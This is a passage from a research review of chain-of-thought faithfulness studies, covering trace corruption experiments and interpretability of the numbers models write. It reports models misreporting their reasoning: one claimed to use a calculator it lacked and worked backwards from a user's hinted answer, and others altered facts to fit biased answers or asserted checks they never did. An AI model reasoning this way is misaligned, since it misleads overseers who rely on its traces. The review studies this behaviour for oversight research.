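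The same features also produced numbers in text with no written calculation, so a date that looks recalled from memory may be the result of a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model predicted 1995 as the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

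### Working backwards to 0.8

The cosine case is more troubling because the model apparently never did the calculation it gave as the source of the number in its trace. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. Without a hint, it appeared to guess the value and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't rule out a calculation that their method misses. For instance, the model might have been more likely to pick values near 1 or −1, where cosines most often fall.

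In another version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. The tracing showed the steps happening in a different order:

1. The network picked up the 4 from the user's message.
2. It also picked up the 5, both from the question and from the words in its own trace announcing the multiplication to come.
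3. It divided 4 by 5.
4. The result activated a feature that made 8 the likeliest next digit, and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine.

To confirm this, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for division by 5, and each time the model's output moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the trace consistently ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same with a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8, though it sometimes wavered before reaching the correct answer.

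The cosine of 23,423 (in radians) is about 0.755, which happens to round to 0.8, so an overseer who checked the line to one decimal place would have accepted it. But the number in that line doesn't come from the calculation written beside it, and only changing the hint or examining the network reveals this.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses this comparison to define two kinds of response that give the hinted answer. A response is motivated if the model would have answered differently without the hint, and aligned if it would have given the same answer anyway. It can be hard to tell from the trace which kind a response is. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) treats motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as separate faults. If Claude had written that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, it would still have fitted the step to the answer, but the trace would have reported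 the step accurately.

Reasoning traces often omit that the model used an answer inserted into the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using such an answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Lindsey and colleagues are careful not to generalize too far from their cases. Their method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are from that quarter. They also had a clear idea of what they would find in the cosine problem. Because the method doesn't explain where the model attends, they can't say why it used the user's 4.

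### Facts that change with the question

A model can fit its numbers to an answer even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films, then swapped the two and asked again. The correct answers to the two versions are opposite, but some models answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible trace each time.

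Suppose one film came out in 1994 and another in 1996, and a model tends to answer no when asked whether one film came out after another. If asked whether the 1994 film is later, it might give both dates correctly and answer no. If asked whether the 1996 film is later, it might wrongly date that film to 1993 and answer no again. Each trace is consistent with its answer, so a reader who saw only the second would have to look up the date to notice the error.

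The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5% from an even split;
- the version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

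| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The 0.04% represents two pairs. The rate rose slightly when the researchers raised the model's thinking limit from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. On some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, the model now made up reasons for a yes or a no.

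In some of these cases, the model changes its argument rather than the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, based on the hemispheres they are in. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Among the models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, changes of fact alone accounted for a median of 52% of the pairs, and changes of argument alone for 18%.

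Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation. The wording of a question might affect which date the model recalls, and the date might then determine the answer. In that case the number would be wrong, but the model would still have based its answer on it. Their best evidence against this is that probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no before the trace began, and that models sometimes kept the facts the same and changed the argument. I find the recall explanation hard to exclude for the pairs in which only the facts changed, and those pairs matter most for written numbers.

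Ambiguous questions can also inflate the rates. Earlier versions of the study reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell to the current range after the researchers removed ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which is more than enough to account for the lowest rates in the table, but not for GPT-4o-mini's.

The same researchers also found models reaching the right answer to competition mathematics problems by steps that don't support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. For $n = 2$ it tried one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints and ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards, but the trace contains no such examination. Its answer, $n = 1$, was correct. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate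 conversation, it judged the deduction invalid.

### Which numbers are likely to be fitted

Whether a written number comes from the stated operation probably depends most on how difficult the step is. Qwen2.5-7B could add 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Haiku could find the square root of 64, and both wrote numbers that came from those operations. Haiku could not compute the cosine, so it wrote either a guess or a number that led to the user's answer. By this reasoning, the 84 in the pen-shop trace probably does come from the stated operation, even if the user mentions a wrong total. The result of multiplying two six-digit numbers in a single step is less likely to, especially if the prompt suggests an answer.

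Recalled figures are harder to judge than calculated ones. An overseer can recompute 14 × 6 from the line itself, but the trace contains nothing to check a release date or a population against. Asking the question the other way round, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, is an easy test when the task allows it.

How often models choose numbers to fit an answer in ordinary calculations is unknown. The rates for comparison questions count pairs of questions, and the strict conditions exclude pairs where the model adjusts a fact in only two out of ten responses or where the answer it leans toward happens to be correct. The 25% and 39% rates for hints come from prompts designed to sway the model, and they measure how often it acknowledges the hint rather than how often it fits numbers to an answer.

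All these studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Among these, models trained to reason at length mostly did better on the comparison questions. More capable models can carry out more steps in one pass, so there should be fewer calculations they can't do and less reason to guess. But a model that can do the whole pen-shop sum without writing may have worked out the 202 before it writes the 84, and the probe results from Qwen2.5-7B don't show whether it would then calculate the 84 at that point or write down a value it already had.

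## What happens when one number in the trace is changed

Even if the 84 in the pen-shop trace came from multiplying 14 by 6, the model might not use it afterwards. A corruption experiment tests whether it does. The experimenter changes the 84 to 87, deletes the text after it and checks whether the model goes on to reach 202 or 211. Most experimenters start from traces that led to the right answer.

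The result depends on several choices, including which number to change. Suppose a shop sold 14 boxes in the question. If the altered line is "14 × 6 = 87", the model can detect the error by multiplying again. If it is "17 × 6 = 102", the arithmetic is correct, and the model can detect the error only by checking the line against the question. In Jia and Mu's example of this second kind, the altered trace has someone buying 7 apples instead of the 3 in the question.

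Experimenters also choose how far to move the number. Gao (2023), in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, moved numbers in GPT-4's traces by at most 3, which would put the 84 between 81 and 87. Jia and Mu usually doubled the number and added 3, which would turn 84 into 171. Zhu and colleagues picked a random number with the same length and first digit, so 84 could become any other number from 80 to 89.

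An error near the start leaves more steps in which the model can carry it forward or correct it. A model that has to answer immediately can't correct the error in writing. A model might also handle its own unfinished reasoning differently from a partial solution that someone gives it in the prompt.

Keeping only correct traces restricts the test to problems the model can solve. On problems it usually gets wrong, the few correct traces may not be typical.

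### The original test

Lanham and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. Most traces had three to six sentences. Another model wrote the mistakes, and each mistake replaced one sentence of a trace. The experimenters judged at least 80% of the mistakes plausible.

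One question asks what percentage of a fictional population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, so a multiple-choice test can miss cases where the model used the altered number.

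The score for each test is the area over a curve that plots the share of unchanged answers against the position of the mistake. This is roughly the average share of answers that changed, so a test would score 0 if no mistake changed an answer.

| Test | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.31 |
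| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.07 |

Mistakes in the trace changed fewer answers on tests where the model was more accurate without a trace, except among three tests in the middle of the range with almost equal scores. The effect had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, writing a trace gained the model only one point, but mistakes changed its answers more often than on any test except AQuA. Only some of these mistakes involved numbers, and the model wrote each continuation with some randomness, so a few answers may have changed because of that randomness alone.

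Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, but to save computing they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tests, the trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On six, it changed the 13-billion model's answer more often than that of any other size, including smaller models, which gained little accuracy from writing a trace. They repeated the comparison on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models more often reached the same answer without a trace, and each model did so more often on shorter sums.

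### When the model needs its written numbers

The strongest evidence that models depend on the numbers they write comes from a small model that can hardly do its task without writing out its steps. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to do long multiplication digit by digit. When they trained it to answer directly, it began to struggle with multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With traces it was almost perfect, even when they removed the words and left only numbers and symbols.

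For 8493 × 7, the trace begins with 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes the digit 1 and carries 2. The next digit comes from 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. When the experimenters changed the carried 2 to a 4, the model continued the procedure with the altered carry. The sum became 67, and the model wrote 59,471 as the product instead of 59,451.

The researchers made 9,999 such changes in products of two four-digit numbers. In 7,383 cases, or 74%, the model's answer exactly matched the prediction from a simulation of the procedure. A model that ignored the changes would almost never match these predictions. However, some of the changes were to the result stated at the end of the trace, where the model only had to copy the changed number to match the prediction.

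Zhu and colleagues call about half of the 2,616 failures shortcut errors. In one, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the lines for 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but a few lines later the model gave the same product it would have given anyway. It had apparently copied 7967 and appended the zeros, as it could whenever it multiplied by 1.

Most of the other failures were ordinary mistakes. In 767 cases the model added the partial products wrongly, and in 496 it wrote a partial product that didn't match its own digits.

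The success rate was higher on a second task, which asks for the largest sum along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For each cell, the model writes the largest total so far, which is the cell's own number plus the larger of the totals above and to the left. Some changes to these totals can't affect the answer, because only the larger of the two is carried forward. In a grid that Zhu and colleagues print, the first row of totals begins 15, 20, 79, and the answer is 498. Changing the 20 to 29 still gives 498, so a model that ignored the change would also get the predicted answer. This may explain part of the higher rate.

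Training a model on a single procedure in which every line follows from earlier ones encourages it to use what it has written. General-purpose models are trained on many kinds of text and have other ways to reach an answer. In *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, Tan (2023) tested three of them on 27 school-level word problems that all three had solved with correct traces. In one problem, a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones. When Tan changed 6 × 20 = 120 in the trace to 6 × 20 = 206, Google's PaLM Bison added 67 to 206 and answered 273.

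Tan also changed the numbers in the questions to measure how often each model could follow a change at all. A change counted as successful if the model gave the answer implied by the change.

| Model | Number changed in the question | Number changed in the trace | Accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 60.3% | 77.4% |
| PaLM Bison | 81.1% | 80.3% | 65.9% |
| Cohere Command | 66.5% | 66.3% | 31.7% |

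Bison and Command followed changes to the trace about as often as changes to the question, so their failures may come mostly from weak arithmetic rather than from ignoring the trace. GPT-3.5, the most accurate of the three, followed changes to the question almost every time but often ignored or corrected changes to the trace.

Tan points out that a model has to read the altered number to correct it. When the model corrects itself, the later text depends causally on that number, since the model would not otherwise have written that there was a mistake, but the final answer doesn't change.

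### Easy word problems and hard arithmetic

The same model can ignore nearly every changed number on one task and follow most of them on another. Jia and Mu tested Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose Google model with 9 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that Tan also used. The model solved 86.5% of the problems, and they then altered a number or an operator in its correct traces. Gemma bypassed the change in 94.5% of cases, corrected it in 1.6% and propagated it in 3.9%.

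They then made the same kinds of change in traces for multistep arithmetic, a task made up of long expressions with brackets. The changes propagated in 64.5% of 939 continuations.

The 3.9% slightly understates the effect of changing a number, because most of the GSM8K changes were to operators, such as a plus that became a minus. Those propagated 2.6% of the time, and changed numbers 8.6%. A separate test compared three sizes of change:

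| Change | Propagation on GSM8K | Propagation on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 6.1% | 68.1% |
| Double | 5.9% | 66.4% |
| Double and add 3 | 8.6% | 64.5% |

On the harder task, adding 1 to a number did slightly more damage than making a large change, which suggests that Gemma did not follow the altered numbers only because large errors derailed it. On GSM8K, Gemma also ignored numbers that were off by one, so it did not seem to ignore changes because the numbers looked implausible.

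Jia and Mu also inserted false statements in words to test whether the kind of change mattered. On GSM8K, for example, a statement gave a wrong total.

| Kind of change | Propagation on GSM8K | Propagation on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of change. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of change for 0.8%. These figures overstate the case. As they acknowledge, the hardest level in the regression contained only changes to numbers and operators, so the regression couldn't compare the two kinds of change there. In the table, the difference between the two kinds on multistep arithmetic is 46 percentage points.

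Their evidence from MMLU is better because every subject has the same four-option format and they inserted the same kinds of false statement in each one. In high-school psychology, where Gemma answered 93% of questions correctly, 7.5% of these statements propagated, compared with 52.2% in college mathematics, where it answered 36% correctly.

Difficulty alone didn't make Gemma follow a changed number. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in four mathematical and logical subjects, including college mathematics, between 7.4% and 18.6% of the changes propagated. Changing numbers also had little effect on tasks that involved counting objects or evaluating true-or-false expressions. A change probably propagates only if the rest of the solution needs the changed number, as it nearly always does in an arithmetic expression.

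### Bypass or self-correction?

How often models notice a changed number is much less certain than how often they propagate it, because the split between bypass and self-correction depended heavily on the classifying model's instructions. Jia and Mu checked the labels by having two people independently classify 500 continuations. The two agreed on 97.4% of the classifications, and on all 500 about whether the error had propagated. Their joint judgement matched the published label in 96.2% of cases for propagation, but in only 76.0% when bypass and self-correction counted as separate categories.

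In most of the disagreements, the published label was self-correction and the people judged the continuation to be a bypass. This happened for 86 of the 119 continuations published as self-corrections. The likely cause is a rule in the instructions that counted silent use of the correct value as self-correction. In one continuation, the altered step stated that "not true" is true, and the model evaluated the expression correctly without comment. The published instructions would classify this as self-correction, although nothing in the text shows that the model noticed the error.

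The check also found some false propagations. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult tasks that includes multistep arithmetic, the program that extracted answers sometimes picked up a stray letter and marked a correct answer wrong. In a small random sample of these tasks, the people counted 6 propagations out of 25, compared with 11 in the published labels. This error should not affect the 64.5%, because the answers behind that figure are whole numbers.

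### Early and late changes

Jia and Mu found that, across all tasks, 33.5% of changes made a quarter of the way through the trace propagated, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. Errors propagated more often when more steps remained, even though extra steps might have given Gemma more chances to recover. The rate rose from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more.

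The position of a change in the trace and the number of steps remaining after it are hard to separate, and both vary with the task. Among traces with three or four steps left, late changes propagated slightly more often than early ones (30.6% versus 29.4%). Many of those late changes came from the harder tasks, where errors propagated more often anyway.

### Weaker models and models trained to reason

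Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each model's accuracy followed by its propagation rate.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
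| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

On every test, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and propagated more errors. When the experimenters changed numbers and operators, its propagation rate was about 12% on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic, so both models show the contrast between easy and hard tasks.

The DeepSeek model doesn't fit this pattern, since it had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K but propagated few errors there. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that encourages a model to check its work. But this model reasons at length inside special markers before writing a shorter solution, and they altered only the shorter solution. If the earlier reasoning was still in the context, the model could instead have copied the correct numbers from it. The accuracy figure may also be misleading, because the model usually scores about 85% on GSM8K with DeepSeek's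 recommended settings.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, avoided the problem by altering the reasoning itself. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each on its own traces for 600 competition mathematics problems. One of their changes was to insert a wrong step written by another model at one of five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Each model then wrote eight continuations, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five were correct.

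The models nearly always recovered. Larger ones did better, and early changes did more harm, as in Jia and Mu's experiment. As they recovered, the models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and some kinds of disruption made the traces more than three times as long.

These results probably overstate how well the models cope with wrong numbers. von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so most were well within the larger models' ability. Some of the supposedly wrong steps they inserted may also have been correct. In their example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The inserted step sets 500 plus the number equal to 12 less than nine times the number, which is correct.

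### Errors in a trace the model didn't write

All the models discussed so far continued traces they had written themselves, though Tan sent the trace back as part of a new prompt. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) instead gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K's reference solutions. The models referred to "the partial solution" in their replies, so they treated these steps as material from the prompt.

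The researchers used 100 problems for each kind of change and compared accuracy after a correct opening with accuracy after an altered one. For an arithmetic error, they gave one equation a wrong result, such as 40 − 7 = 89. For a unit change, they wrote the same quantity in a different unit, such as 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes.

| Model | Change in accuracy after an arithmetic error | Change in accuracy after a unit change |
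|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 points | −33 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −6 | −6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −5 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 |

With 100 problems, one percentage point is a single answer, so the order of the models in the lower half of the table means little. But the gap between the smallest and largest models is far too big to be due to chance.

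GPT-4o-mini carried some errors forward without any sign of doubt. Given 42 + 14 = 54 in a problem about buttons, it halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, where 89 appeared in place of 33, Gemini 3 Flash identified the 89 as a typo and used 33. Mistral Large first wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then used 33 without identifying the error.

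To summarise the effect of size, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal divide accuracy after the altered opening by accuracy after the correct one:

$$R = \frac{\text{Acc}(\tau')}{\text{Acc}(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the correct opening and $\tau'$ the altered one, so a model that loses no accuracy has $R = 1$. With each tenfold increase in model size, $R$ rose by about 0.19 for arithmetic errors and about 0.07 for unit changes. These slopes are rough because they rely on guessed sizes for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

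The unit results are hard to interpret because the altered number is still valid and some questions don't specify a unit, so a model could use the number properly and still be marked wrong. But other errors were real, as when GPT-4o-mini was asked how many minutes it would take to wash some windows and was given the total as 9,600 seconds. It correctly worked out 160 minutes, then converted that back to seconds and answered 9,600.

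Jia and Mu also tested Llama 3.1 8B, with quite different results. In their experiment, arithmetic errors lowered its score by 35 points when it continued reference solutions. When it continued its own traces here, only about 12% of numerical changes propagated. The source of the trace may matter, and so may the kind of error, since many of Jia and Mu's changes were to operators.

The choice of problems probably matters as well. In their experiment, Llama solved 55.3% of GSM8K on its own, and they tested it only on those problems. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal included problems regardless of whether the model could solve them alone, and Llama solved 96% of them when given a correct opening. It very likely needed the opening steps to solve some of these, and could not easily have replaced a wrong number in those steps.

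### How much does difficulty explain?

A model seems to depend on a written number mostly when it can't easily get the result another way. This accounts for the two most extreme results. The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained could not multiply long numbers without a trace, and it followed 74% of the changes. Gemma could solve most school word problems, and it ignored nearly all of the changes.

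The same explanation applies within a single trace. Zhu's model used an altered carry for the next digit but not for a multiplication by 1000, where it could copy the number. Difficulty should be judged for the step that would use the number as well as for the whole problem, because a hard calculation can contain easy steps where the model doesn't need what it wrote earlier.

In most of these experiments, difficulty varied together with something else. GSM8K and multistep arithmetic also differ in wording and length, and large models also differ from small ones in training. A cleaner experiment would lengthen one kind of calculation a step at a time and change a number in the trace at each length. Lanham and colleagues came closest with their sums of 2 to 16 numbers, but they removed the whole trace instead of changing a number in it.

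Accuracy with a trace is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Gemma's 86.5% on GSM8K doesn't show how often it could have answered without writing. A model might solve a problem reliably only because it writes every step, and it would then score high but still depend heavily on its numbers. Zhu's model, for example, had nearly perfect accuracy on multiplication and depended strongly on its numbers. Lanham and colleagues measured accuracy without a trace, which is a better guide to difficulty, and in their results it tracked the effect of mistakes well.

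Training probably has a separate effect on whether a model recovers from a changed number. A model that habitually checks its steps can correct a wrong number even in a problem it could not solve without writing out its reasoning. This could explain some of the recovery in reasoning models, although the experiments so far don't separate the effect of training well from the ease of the problems.

This suggests that a strong current model would usually still answer 202 to the pen-shop problem after someone changed the 84 to 87. It is much weaker evidence about calculations with dozens of dependent steps, because the small losses of the largest models in *Fragile Thoughts* were measured on solutions of 3 to 10 steps, many of which those models could probably work out again from the question.

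## Why a changed number often has no effect

Suppose an experimenter changes the 84 in the pen-shop trace to 87 and the model still answers 202. The model may have used the correct value from elsewhere in the text, for instance if the trace states it twice. It may have recalculated 14 × 6 from the question. It may also have detected that the 87 is wrong and given it less weight than an ordinary number. These can happen together, because a model that discounts the 87 still needs another source for the 84.

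When changing a written 84 to 87 has no effect on the answer, the model may never have needed the 84, because it had another copy of the number or could easily redo the step. Or the model may have discounted the 87 because it was wrong, in which case it might have relied completely on the 84 if the number had been left unchanged.

### Small changes in GPT-4's traces

In 2023, Gao took GSM8K word problems that GPT-4 had solved with a reasoning trace, changed one randomly chosen number in the trace by at most 3, and had the model rewrite everything after it. GPT-4 failed to carry the change through to its answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 33% for GPT-3.5, which had solved about half as many of the original problems.

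GPT-4 might have reached the right answer despite a changed number because it could solve the problems without a trace. Gao tested this using only problems that GPT-4 got right with a trace and wrong without one. GPT-4 still reached the right answer after 65% of the changes. Each test used about 100 problems, so the difference between 68% and 65% means little.

The 65% figure rules out the simplest explanation, that GPT-4 has the final answer from the start and ignores the trace. Other explanations remain possible. A model that can't solve a whole problem in one pass can often redo a single step. And because Gao picked numbers at random, some were presumably copied from the question, where GPT-4 could read them again.

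### How voting hides dependence

Suppose the 252 appears three times in a trace and the model uses whichever value appears most often. If an experimenter changes any one copy, the other two remain and the model still subtracts 50 from 252. An experimenter who changes only one number at a time will therefore find no dependence on any of the three copies, even though the answer depends on them together.

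Gao tried to measure such joint influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The procedure replaces numbers with underscores in many combinations and measures how much restoring each one raises the probability of a later number. A number's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the numbers could be restored. The three copies of 252 are interchangeable, so each would get a third of their combined share.

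In one example trace, more capable models spread these shares over more of the earlier numbers. The spread was equivalent to about three equally important numbers for GPT-4 and about two for an early GPT-3 model. This is a single trace, and the method treats the numbers as if they could appear in any order, which doesn't fit text very well. But the result suggests one reason why changing a single number affects stronger models less.

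A more direct test is to change every copy of a number. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They put 256 traces into one fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then continues "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546." The 511 appears twice, first as a result and then as the start of the next addition. They changed the hundreds digit in both copies, for example to make 611, and checked whether the next sum changed to match.

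| Number changed | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

Changing either copy alone has almost no effect on the next number, but changing both determines it every time. With both changed, the trace contains the false equation 111 + 400 = 611. The model could have added 111 and 400 again, but it never did. A disagreement between the two copies seems to have affected the model far more than the false sum did.

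When Kang and colleagues changed both the second 511 and the 400 in the preceding sum, the model followed the change 52.7% of the time, even though the first 511 still contradicted it. So the model's output appears to depend on the balance between several parts of the text, much as in the voting example.

The researchers also found that the model always copied the first 511 into the second position, even when they had altered it. If GPT-OSS made a mistake at the first 511 and kept to this format, it would repeat the mistake in the next line, and the two copies would agree. Editing only one copy creates a contradiction that the model's own errors often wouldn't.

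### A score for each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, allow for spare copies in their True-Thinking Score (TTS). For each sentence of a trace, they cut the trace off after that sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. They repeat this for all four combinations of the sentence intact or altered and the text before it intact or altered. To alter a sentence, they change its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. If the sentence being scored has no numbers, they delete it.

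$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\text{necessity}| + |\text{sufficiency}|\right)$$

Necessity is the change in probability when they alter the sentence and leave the earlier text intact. Sufficiency is the same change when the earlier text is altered too. Suppose the sentence is "84 × 3 = 252" and the model gives these probabilities to 202:

| Earlier text | Sentence intact | Sentence altered | Difference |
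|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is half of 0.55, or 0.275. Judging by the first row alone, the sentence would seem to hardly matter. In the second row, the earlier numbers no longer support the right answer, and the model depends heavily on the sentence.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues applied the score to recent open models on MATH, a set of competition problems. They call a sentence decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. Nearly 60% of sentences were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Most of the decorative sentences were intermediate calculations. But most sentences in a mathematical trace probably contain a calculation, so this doesn't show that calculations are more likely than other sentences to be decorative.

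Some of the examples look dispensable. In one, a model has already found that the side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches. It then writes that it will compute the value more accurately, gets 4.1421356 and rounds it to 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scores below 0.005.

But a sentence can also score low because the model can't answer yet. Suppose a problem needs twenty more steps after "14 × 6 = 84". If the experimenter stops the trace there and asks for the final answer, the model may give the right answer a probability of 1% whether the line contains 84 or 87. Because the probability doesn't change, the sentence scores zero, even if every later step would have depended on the 84. Zhao and colleagues found that later sentences score higher on average, which is what we would expect if this happens often. The reported shares of decorative sentences are therefore probably too high,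 though nobody has measured by how much.

They also deleted sentences instead of falsifying them. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the sentences and asked again for the answer, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. However, a finished trace usually contains its result near the end, and *The Readout Shortcut* found that small models often just copy the last number.

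Training experiments give better evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces, then let it write its own. On MATH, its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. (They report a 66% reduction, but a fall from 732 to 488 is a reduction of one third.) The model could evidently solve the problems with much less text than it had been writing.

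### Copying errors and calculation errors

How easily a model recovers should depend on where it can find the right value. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this on GPT-4 with three kinds of error:

- A copying error changes a number that the question or an earlier line already states correctly. In one trace about a vineyard that yields 5 tons of grapes an acre, the 5 became a 7.
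- A calculation error changes a result where it first appears, so the right value is nowhere in the earlier text.
- A propagated calculation error changes the first two appearances of a result, so that the wrong value has a second copy to support it.

Yee and colleagues used four sets of word problems and moved each number by at most 3. They checked by hand that the altered numbers were essential to the solution, which removes one weakness of Gao's test. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered as follows:

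| Error | Right answer | Recovery visible in the text | Silent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.0% | 58.1% | 36.9% |
| Calculation | 78.6% | 51.8% | 26.8% |
| Propagated calculation | 26.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

The order was the same on the other three sets. GPT-4 almost always corrected a number it could look up, and usually corrected one it had to recalculate. It mostly accepted a wrong result that appeared twice. This agrees with the result for the two copies of 511, although this test used a different model and ordinary word problems.

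A single continuation can use both the wrong value and the right one. In one problem, Carmen has 100 dollars, Samantha has 25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has 50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's 125 to 123 in two places. GPT-4 then added 50 to 123 to get 173 for Daisy, but used 125 for Samantha when it added up the three amounts. It answered 398. The correct total is 400, and using 123 throughout would have given 396. A score based only on the final answer would not show that the model used both values.

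### Working the number out again

The 78.6% for calculation errors is good evidence that models recompute. The text before the error didn't contain the right value, so GPT-4 must have recalculated it or used a result its network had already computed before the edit.

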